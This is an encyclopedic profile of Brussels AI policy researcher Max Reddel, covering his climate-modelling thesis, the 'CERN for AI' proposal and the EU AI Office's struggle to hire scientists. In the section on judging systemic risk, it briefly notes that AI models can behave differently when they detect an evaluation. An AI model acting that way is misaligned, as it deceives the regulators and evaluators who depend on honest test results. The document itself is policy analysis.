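# Max Reddel on advanced AI and European policy

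## Max Reddel's career and the institutions he works with

Max Reddel is a policy researcher in Brussels who works on how the European Union should respond to advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them. He ran the advanced AI programme of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, until 2026, when CFG turned the programme into an independent foundation, Arq, which he now leads.

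Three proposals recur in the work he has signed. The first is for Europe to build a large public laboratory for trustworthy AI, called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre that European states run together near Geneva. The second is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to employ enough scientists to judge those models itself. The third is for Europe to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

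Reddel wrote very little of this alone. He is the eighth of eleven authors on the AGI report and the last of five on *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the main laboratory proposal. Name order is a poor guide to who had which idea, and a programme director shapes much that he does not draft, but the arguments belong to the groups that signed them.

### Career

Reddel came to AI policy from advocacy and climate modelling. As chief communications officer of the Giordano Bruno Foundation Switzerland, he handled strategy and advocacy on extreme poverty, animal welfare and institutional decision-making, according to *Max Reddel*, a staff profile from the Centre for Future Generations. He was then Deep Uncertainty Lead at the Odyssean Institute, a role closer to his academic training. His work there combined horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of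 change), citizens' deliberation and computer simulation to find policies that hold up against catastrophic risks.

The same profile lists his academic background as AI, policy analysis, sociology, philosophy and cognitive science. The Org's *Max Reddel*, an entry in an online staff directory, adds a bachelor's degree in AI at Radboud University. That entry deserves little weight because it still lists him as studying for a Delft master's degree that he finished in 2022.

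Reddel joined the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), then called the International Center for Future Generations, in November 2022. In an undated notice, *Announcing*, CFG announced his promotion to head of the advanced AI programme after he had worked as one of its researchers. He held the post by 2024 at the latest, since European Forum Alpbach's speaker page for that year's conference in Austria, *Max Reddel*, lists him as Advanced AI Director.

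He also holds several outside roles. He sits on the board of the Talos Network, which recruits and trains people for AI governance jobs in the EU. He is a forecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects expert judgements on AI capabilities, policy and social effects. For an MIT project, he helps rank the global risks from AI in a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds. He also belongs to an expert coalition that advises the European Commission on technology under its strategy for fairness between generations. These details come from the Centre for Future Generations, his employer at the time, and don't show how good his forecasts are.

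### Deep uncertainty and the Delft thesis

*Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation*, Reddel's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, follows the policy analyst Robert Lempert in using the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people lack consensus on the outside forces acting on a system, how the system works, or which outcomes matter. An insurer that covers house fires faces ordinary risk, because decades of records give the odds, whereas deep uncertainty begins where such records run out. Disagreement about outcomes can be enough by itself. Two governments may accept the same climate science and still want different policies because one prioritizes growth and the other prioritizes preventing flood damage.

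Analysts who work on deep uncertainty run a model thousands of times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which a policy fails. They favour robust options, which do acceptably well across many futures even if they are best in none. A conventional analyst feeds a best guess into the model and picks the policy that scores highest, which is risky under deep uncertainty because that policy may fail badly if the guess is wrong.

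Reddel applied this approach to climate policy using RICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that divides the world into twelve regions. In the model, economic output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming damages the next period's output. Reddel had already reorganised PyRICE, a Delft version of the model, during an internship, and he published the code with the thesis. A policy in PyRICE consists of four settings: the savings rate, the year in which the world reaches net-zero emissions, and two rates that determine how much future consumption and damage count today. Nine other quantities are uncertain, including population growth, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the price of clean technology.

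His question concerned what such models try to maximise. The usual target is a single number, welfare:

W = Σ U(C) · R · L

Here U(C) is the utility people get from consumption, R a discount factor that shrinks the weight of later years, and L the population; the model adds up the product over time. Climate damage enters only indirectly, by lowering the output available for later consumption. Building on an earlier Delft thesis by Kulkarni, Reddel treated damage as a separate kind of harm and gave it a sum of its own, welfare loss:

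W(loss) = Σ V(Ω) · R(d) · L

V(Ω) is the disutility of damage, and R(d) is its own discount factor. Reddel kept the two apart partly for a mathematical reason. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for ranked preferences can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Later writers argued that the result also applies to merging objectives, so that a few objectives determine the answer without anyone having chosen them. Reddel wanted decision-makers to see the trade-offs before setting priorities.

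He combined each side of this split with each of four views of what a fair distribution is, which made eight versions of the problem. All eight reward high welfare and penalise warming above 2°C.

| View of fairness | Added goal for consumption | Added goals when damage counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the largest total | None | Low welfare loss |
| Sufficientarian: enough for everyone | Few people below a poverty line, and none far below it | Low welfare loss; few people with damage above 5% of consumption, and none far above it |
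| Egalitarian: equal shares | Low inequality of consumption between regions | Low welfare loss; low inequality of damage relative to consumption |
| Prioritarian: the worst-off first | High income for the poorest group | Low welfare loss; low damage, relative to consumption, for the hardest-hit region |

To find policies, Reddel first ran Nordhaus's own policy through 30,000 scenarios, picked out 4,351 with especially bad outcomes, and chose four of these that differed from one another as much as possible. He then used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and varies them over many rounds, to search for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on another. The methods chapter reports 64 runs, which matches eight versions times four scenarios times two random starting points, but the results chapter reports 32. He narrowed the output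 to between 12 and 18 policies per version and tested those against 50 bad scenarios and 50 random ones.

On most measures, including temperature and economic damage, counting damage separately changed the results more than switching from one view of fairness to another. The exception was welfare, where the view of fairness mattered more. The main result follows partly from the set-up, because the algorithm had reducing damage as a goal in the versions that counted it separately. Those versions ought to do better on damage, and Reddel grants that this "should not be a huge surprise".

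When the egalitarian version had equality of consumption as its added goal, the algorithm nearly always chose net zero in 2065, the earliest year the model allowed, and this version beat the others on most measures apart from welfare. A fairly small change, adding equality of damage to the goals, made it the worst on almost every measure. The algorithm equalized damage by letting every region suffer a lot, rather than by keeping damage low everywhere. Reddel calls this outcome "shared misery". An earlier Delft student, Tjallingii, had found the egalitarian version slow to cut emissions even without a damage goal. Reddel attributes the conflict between their results to how the goals were worded. Tjallingii's version pursued only equality, while Reddel's also rewarded welfare and limited warming.

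Robustness was modest. In the median result, warming exceeded 2°C in 21 to 25 of the 30 decades up to 2305 under the four harsh scenarios, depending on the version, and in 0 to 6 under random scenarios. Four scenarios are also few for so many goals, and Reddel concedes that they were not well spread. He has weaker support for his suggestion that separating damage matters more than the much-debated choice of damage function, the formula that turns warming into economic loss. He bases it on this result combined with a preliminary test of his own, which compared the damage function only with the views of fairness.

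Whatever goals it is given, the model leaves out climate tipping points and sets policy for the whole world at once, without representing bargaining between regions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies* (2025), co-written by two of Reddel's thesis supervisors, addresses the second limitation by using multiple agents to represent the interaction between policy actors. Reddel concluded that modellers should state their moral assumptions openly and that decision-makers should help choose them, since there is "no correct way to frame a complex real-world problem".

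### From CFG to Arq

Reddel was at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) less than three months after defending the thesis. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, describes CFG as a Brussels think tank that wants emerging technologies to serve humanity's best interests. Its subjects include AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. According to the programme's page, *Advanced AI*, the advanced AI team started from the premise that "we still don't know what 'safe AI' is". The page names eight people, several of whom co-wrote reports with Reddel.

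CFG relies mainly on philanthropy. Its seed money, which covers basic costs for five years, came from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, through which CFG co-founder Steven Schuurman donates. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Our funding*, the Dreamery Foundation has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties. Grants for particular programmes come from, among others, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ARIA, a British state research agency. CFG refuses "primary funding" from governments and corporations, but this rule still allows project grants from public bodies. Some donors already take AI risk seriously, which is relevant when CFG reports that concern about AGI is growing, though it does not make the research wrong.

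In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says that preparation for AGI has moved from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions, and that such a fast-moving field needs its own institution. The board therefore moved CFG's existing advanced AI work into Arq, under Reddel. Arq is to continue that work and extend it to the readiness of institutions and the resilience of society. CFG keeps AI among its subjects, so Arq has not taken over the whole field. The claim about a mainstream priority is CFG's own assessment, made in a notice that also praises the team's influence.

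Some of the staff moved too. By June 2026, Daan Juijn, the corresponding author of the CERN for AI blueprint, was Arq's director of research, and Alex Petropoulos, its first-named author, was chief of staff. Both helped write Europe 2031, a fictional scenario about a Europe that falls behind in AI. Reddel is not one of its authors, who took part in a personal capacity. On Europe 2031's *About* (2026) page, they describe Arq as a Brussels think tank "focused on preparing Europe for transformative AI".

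CFG describes Arq as financially and operationally independent, so CFG's donor list does not show who funds Arq. The scenario discloses that Arq paid for items such as the website and professional translation, and that the project took nothing from the AI industry. That assurance does not extend to Arq's own income.

### The Commission, the AI Act and the AI Office

Most of Reddel's proposals need action from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the ministers of the member states then amend and adopt. It also enforces many of those laws and runs most of the EU's spending programmes. A public AI laboratory would probably need the Commission's backing for both its legal basis and its budget.

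The EU adopted the AI Act, its main law on AI, in 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and power products such as chatbots. Their developers must document how they built a model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

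The Act sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. It presumes this risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act leaves much of the technical detail open. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

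The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all this. National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it relies on the AI Office to do so. If the office cannot judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate, no national regulator is responsible for judging them instead.

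## A European "CERN for AI"

In July 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She gave few details. That September, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues tried to supply more in *CERN for AI*, a report on which Reddel is the last of four authors. They propose a public institution, with its own researchers and computers, that would work out how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and build models on that basis.

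In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers had proposed a narrower "CERN for AI in Science", one of several rival plans that Renda (2024) discusses in *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. Their institute, EDIRAS, would operate across the continent and give scientists computing power, data and training to use AI in their own fields. Critics called it too narrow, too scattered and short of a concrete budget, according to Best of AI's *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024). EDIRAS would help scientists such as chemists use AI models, whereas CERN for AI would study and build them. CERN for AI also differs from a subsidy, which lets a company choose what to build and keep the product. A public body would choose the research, and companies could add money or license the results.

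### The argument and the objections to it

The case for spending public money on this depends on four claims, the first being that the technology is important. Juijn and colleagues expect advanced AI to matter so much that losing access to it would resemble losing electricity in the last century. Their economic evidence is mainly market forecasts from consultancies, and they admit that the exact value is unclear. The risk is that progress stalls after Europe has bought a very expensive set of chips. They answer that investors don't expect a stall, since the largest cloud companies had nearly doubled their spending on data centres in a year. This is weak evidence, because investors can all be wrong together, but the technical side of the forecast has held up. Juijn and colleagues noted that prediction markets expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems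 reached that standard in July 2025, and a year later two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

They also claim that progress needs scale. The largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as much computation as the largest of 2010, and models have improved fairly reliably as developers added parameters and data. Compute also attracts researchers, because universities can't offer them enough of it to test their ideas. In January 2025, the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively modest resources, challenged this claim about scale. Petropoulos and colleagues took it as good news for Europe. They argued that progress now depended more on reinforcement learning after the initial training and on extra computation while a model answers, which gave newcomers a chance to compete.

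This is a fair reply to people who think Europe is too late, but it weakens the case for spending €30 billion to take part. The blueprint acknowledges in a footnote that the link between investment and capability may have weakened, yet it keeps the 2024 budget. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* gives a better answer, which is that DeepSeek's efficient models still required infrastructure worth billions. The response is an institutional submission, not a statement of Reddel's personal view.

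Juijn and colleagues think no European company or government could do this alone. The best European model at the time, from the French company Mistral, ranked 11th on a public leaderboard, and Mistral had raised most of its money from American investors. The EU planned to spend €800 million over three years on AI infrastructure for its supercomputers, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter. But the EU would struggle to pay for CERN for AI too. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, and CERN for AI would need a third of that in three years. Juijn and colleagues agree that moving the money within the EU budget is unrealistic, and suggest joint borrowing, as in the pandemic, or a pool of EU, national and company funds.

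Renting chips from cloud companies would cost less at first, but Juijn and colleagues reject it as a main strategy because it would leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers. However, their plan is to buy the chips from Nvidia, an American company. Europe would control the machines it bought but would still depend on the US government's goodwill for the next generation.

Finally, they claim that neither foreign companies nor regulation will make AI trustworthy. They cite OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the promised compute, and Google DeepMind's admission that its security could not stop a state from stealing its models. On regulation, they point out that even if a developer avoids the EU market, its product can still help someone attack European computers. Law is also slow. The Commission began drafting the AI Act in 2020, and some duties were not set to apply until 2027.

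None of this shows that a public laboratory would do better, and the authors grant that governments often fail to serve the common good. But they argue that companies have an incentive to copy one another and take the easiest route, so a laboratory without a product deadline could fund approaches that companies neglect. These include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour. This is a good argument for a research institute but a weaker one for a European rival to OpenAI.

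The plan contains some of both, so it is open to the objection that another well-funded developer would intensify the race that the authors blame for cut corners. They say Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at their current methods. Yet they warn that rivals will entrench their lead unless Europe acts quickly, and the 2025 blueprint requires an institution that could one day extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution adopt a safety framework whose rules tighten as models cross set capability thresholds. That would help, but the governments funding the laboratory would still want results while competitors were releasing theirs.

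### What €30–35 billion would buy

To be competitive by 2026, Juijn and colleagues wanted about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips. They would spread these over one to five campuses, because chips that share a training run must exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange. Researchers would work at a single hub in a well-connected city, while the computers could go wherever there was land and steady, clean power.

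The authors' estimate comes to €31.5 billion over three years, and they publish enough of their assumptions to check it:

| Item | Published figure | Figure from the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 superchips at €65,000 | €13 billion | €13.0 billion |
| Connections between chips, at 43% of the chip cost | €5 billion | €5.6 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion | €6.6 billion |
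| 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Energy at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion | €0.9 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | €1.0 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €31.5 billion |

The published figure for connections is too low and the one for energy too high, but the errors cancel out. Across the €30–35 billion range, the total budget works out at €150,000–175,000 per superchip, more than twice the price of the superchip itself. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than €1 billion. Replacing the chips is a bigger worry, because Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Members would therefore have to pay for new chips soon after the first budget ran out. That short life also limits the 2024 report's fallback of renting the chips to companies and academics if the research fails.

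In the report's best-known comparison, Juijn and colleagues count about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer network, against the 1.8 million that Microsoft reportedly aimed to have by the end of 2024. They call this "roughly a 100x difference", but by number alone the ratio is about 56 to 1. The rest has to come from chip quality, which is plausible because only 4,480 of the EuroHPC chips were H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of the previous generation. However, the report doesn't show the calculation, and the Microsoft figure was a target. The comparison is also between a company that sells computing worldwide and a public network for researchers.

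EuroHPC has grown since. Its JUPITER supercomputer is among the ten most powerful in the TOP500 ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, and most big commercial AI clusters don't appear in it.

The 2026 target now looks modest. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), estimated that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of IT power. CERN for AI would have had half as much in total, and a tenth as much at each of its five campuses if the power were split evenly. A laboratory of this size could do serious research and train large models, but by late 2026 it would not have matched the leading companies, several of which run more than one big site.

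For security, the authors use a scale from RAND, an American think tank, that runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. Open research would have SL1 or SL2 protection, while dangerous models and defence-related work would have SL3 or SL4. The authors expect attacks as strong as the fourth of RAND's five grades, but their immediate requirement for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is only SL3. RAND rates that level only against criminal groups and insiders.

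The project would also be more secretive than CERN itself. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work, while CERN for AI would keep some research closed and might develop tools for cyber defence and intelligence. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution release its models openly at first, license the weights to vetted companies as the risks grow, and keep the most dangerous models on its own servers.

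Once screened, companies would contribute money, data and experience of building products. Member countries would share the returns through a shareholder system that favours smaller states but still encourages larger ones to invest more. The proposal includes no formula for dividing the returns, which would probably be among the hardest things to negotiate.

### The 2025 blueprint

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up CERN for AI as a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can create for research partnerships under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Good Lobby, which CFG commissioned to compare six existing institutions, judged this form the best fit. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, develop commercial products, admit some non-EU countries and set its own pay. The real CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, a form Petropoulos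 and colleagues reject because it takes too long to set up.

Their precedent is EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking that began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Its hiring record is less encouraging. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC could recruit only 21 additional people, for a total of 36, while CERN for AI would need 3,000. The authors blame restrictive rules that EuroHPC accepted voluntarily. EuroHPC also pointed to the shortage of specialists, which looser rules would not fix.

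A board with one political representative from each member country would control the institution. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint an executive director but stay out of daily management. One group of independent experts would audit whether the work still served the mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models. Companies could advise the institution but not govern it. The proposal includes Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, and would let later members join on terms that exclude them from sensitive work.

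The research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would defend a plan during a three-month trial and then have wide freedom for five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the open research, while in-house teams would handle sensitive projects and the largest models. This would give more countries a share of the money without breaking up the central hub.

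At least 25% of resources would go to foundational research on making AI reliable and understandable. That minimum is low for an institution whose stated purpose is to pioneer the science of trustworthy AI, even if its programmes for building models and applications would use the results.

The funding chapter is less convincing. It names plausible sources, starting with the EU, national governments and companies, and later adding licence fees and rent for spare compute. But the 2024 report had called reallocation within the EU budget unrealistic, while the blueprint says "substantial resources" could be redirected within the current one. It also calls the cost a fraction of the €34–114 billion that the European Parliament's research service estimates Europe needs each year for digital innovation, but this compares a three-year total with an annual one. Spread over three years, the cost of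 CERN for AI would be about a tenth to a third of the annual need.

### What Reddel has said about it

Reddel addresses the idea most directly in an op-ed he wrote with Bálint Pataki in September 2024, shortly after former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published his report on European competitiveness. They concentrate on scale, leadership, security and benefit sharing. They want the Commission to hire someone from industry who has already built large AI clusters, because late infrastructure is a chronic European problem.

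They also say the project could give the EU "a multi-trillion euro market share". The forecasts in the 2024 report are for the whole world market, so the claim depends on a large European share, which they don't argue for. They expect the institution to avoid dangerous competition because it would serve society rather than shareholders, although the same article proposes paying dividends to participating countries and companies.

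In the Center for Future Generations' press release for the report, *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024), Reddel called the project "a crucial step to secure Europe's economic future". He later sat on a panel about industrial policy with a Council official, an Oxford academic and the head of a Flemish AI research programme. ICFG's *Silicon dreams, European realities* lists the panel's questions, including whether trustworthy AI could be an economic advantage for Europe, but not the answers.

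### What the EU did instead

In February 2025 von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission's main offer was gigafactories, very large computing centres for AI. A CFG representative quoted in Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025) welcomed the money and asked where the sites would be and who would run them. In the same article Elliot Jones, of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, objected that CERN's founders had wanted international collaboration on fundamental science, not simply bigger facilities. The objection applies mainly to the gigafactories, but also to some extent to CFG's proposal, since more than three-quarters of its budget goes on chips, connections and buildings.

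The EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. It hopes for over €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of this was committed and that the chips would still be American. The hoped-for total is close to the price of CERN for AI, but the money would be spread over more sites and would buy compute without a common research programme. CFG expected the EU to control only a share of the compute proportional to its public funding, which would be about a third on these figures.

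RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), the Commission's initiative to pool resources for AI in science, is closer to the research half of the plan. In its submission, CFG asked the Commission to make RAISE an independent body with a central team, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, and to give it the public share of gigafactory compute. The Commission's programme has been looser. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* describes the Commission's AI for Science work as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls, and argues that neither this nor the gigafactories much resemble CERN. Separate grants can pay for good research, but they don't bring the researchers together in one place.

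CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a viewpoint in which Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen, and Morten Irgens make a similar complaint. They want one research centre with its own infrastructure and long-term public funding. Their proposal is stricter about location than CFG's design, which puts the researchers and the computers in different places and sends part of the work to partners elsewhere.

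The project closest to CFG's proposal was the European Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in early 2026. In its institutional response, *Frontier AI initiative*, CFG praised the project's aim of more reliable models and asked for a clearer mission, better security and faster decision-making. On 2 December 2026, months later than planned, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as a public-private effort to advance European research on sovereign AI.

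Like CERN for AI, EFAI pools money across borders, has no profit motive and will look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, instead of copying existing products. But it is far smaller. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at just over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of CFG's figure. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents from a French news report, also lists 100 million hours of GPU time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the 400,000 in CFG's plan.

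CFG itself cites an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, and says the cost of developing them grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. EFAI's first-year budget would barely be large enough, even if it spent everything on training. It could still find a better method at small scale, but would need much more money, or a partner with a gigafactory, to turn the method into a leading model.

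An EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI expects to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, at least four months into that period. Such deadlines deserve some scepticism, since Reddel and Pataki were already warning in 2024 that the EU might be on its last chance.

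## Expertise and enforcement at the EU AI Office

The AI Office opened in 2024 and already had a law to enforce. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that enforcing it requires scientists whom the leading AI companies would also want to hire.

CFG's website gives no date for this op-ed, but its contents suggest September or October 2024. Kroet (2024) reported the Office's launch on 29 May, and Petropoulos and Reddel complain that two senior posts were still empty more than 100 days later. They also oppose a plan to choose the lead scientific adviser from among existing EU officials. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that plan on 3 September in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*, and the Commission had dropped it by 25 October.

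The AI Office has to judge whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and Petropoulos and Reddel argue that AI companies compete fiercely for the people who can do this. They want the Office to have such people at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers. They care most about the lead scientific adviser, who will influence whom the Office hires and how it works. They argue that without a well-qualified leader, the Office will struggle to attract other experts. They think it "highly unlikely" that the EU institutions already employ someone suitable, since a good candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company.

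They cite Britain and the United States as evidence. In less than three months, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at leading AI companies. The American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. The 50-year total doesn't measure how many people Britain hired or how good they were, and neither institute had a law like the AI Act to enforce. Still, the comparison shows that a government can recruit such people quickly.

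### What judging systemic risk involves

The first test is the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating a model's count is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Anyone with the developer's figures can do this calculation.

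The harder problem is that the threshold measures the size of the training run, not the danger. Soder and Prović (2025) call it a crude proxy in *From Code to Compliance*. Prović works at the AI Office, though the paper isn't an official position. The drafters of the Code of Practice expected its strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, while about 33 models were over the threshold in July 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models. The Commission can update the threshold, and it can also designate models below it on grounds that include dataset size and the number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

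The developer of a model in this category has to manage its risks, and the Code explains how. The developer first writes a safety framework that sets out how much risk is too much. It then tests the model at fixed points during development. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. In others, known as red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. The developer compares the results with its own thresholds and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. It must also send the AI Office a safety report around the time of release. In some circumstances it has to bring in outside evaluators.

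Most of the Office's work is therefore checking other people's science. A developer may truthfully report that its model failed a dangerous task, but the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. Models can also behave differently when they detect an evaluation, as The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* notes. The Code requires "state of the art" safeguards without listing them, so officials must know the research well enough to recognise them. All this supports the op-ed's premise, because a lawyer can check that a safety report arrived on time but not whether its conclusions follow from the tests.

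Soares (2026) writes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, which leaves the Office with more to assess itself.

### How the hiring went

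By mid-June 2024 the Commission had filled all the Office's leading positions except the lead scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) repeated an early report that the safety job would go to Dragoș Tudorache, a politician who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, but he didn't get the post.

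Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* that the Commission had found nobody suitable among EU officials and would consider outsiders, which confirmed what Petropoulos and Reddel had said about the internal search. Applications closed in December 2024, but both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

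Pay was one reason the AI Office struggled to hire technical staff. Recent advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily make seven figures. Recruitment also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

Nationality further limited the pool of candidates. Transformer reports that Commission staff must be EU citizens and that there is informal pressure to spread jobs across the 27 member states. But when the Commission appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition cases in 2023, it said that EU institutions can employ other nationals under certain conditions. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission still preferred a European for the adviser's post.

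The British institute had fewer of these problems:

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Staff in 2025 | More than 125 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 | About 90 |
| Nationality | EU citizens, with exceptions | Nearly any, for many technical roles |
| Power to fine AI companies | From August 2026 | None |

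Britain started with almost two and a half times as much money, according to CFG's budget figures and the exchange rates Transformer used. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two bodies do different jobs, but it suggests the op-ed overstates how much it matters who leads the Office. Britain could pay more, hire faster and choose from more candidates, and a distinguished adviser in Brussels would not have changed the EU's pay scales.

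The Office also hired some strong researchers without one. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. It may have missed others, and at least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025.

Both posts are now filled. Matthieu Delescluse became head of AI safety in December 2025, almost 19 months after the launch. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, credits him with two decades of experience in digital policy. Petropoulos and Reddel had admired a different kind of background in the British and American hires.

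The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). He is the outside scientist the op-ed had called for. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which means checking mathematically that a system will behave as intended even when chance affects it. The op-ed considered the post so important in large part because the adviser could shape the first rounds of hiring, but Abate arrived too late to do that.

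A Commission official told Soares that by July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in safety and 34 in compliance. Earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had said the safety unit had over 40. Most of its staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that safety and compliance needed at least 200 people between them, compared with the 72 they had. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes the addition of 38 staff as already under way, but these posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

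The Commission also draws on outside experts. In late 2025 it gave contracts to METR and EquiStamp, which test AI models, and to Epoch AI, which tracks the field, to help officials assess the risk of humans losing control of AI. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model by majority vote, and the Commission may then designate the model as a systemic risk.

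One member is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher whose place on the British institute's advisory board had impressed Petropoulos and Reddel. The panel admits Americans and other non-EU nationals, which avoids one of the Office's hiring limits. But most members have academic jobs, and the Office's own staff still have to decide what to do with the panel's advice.

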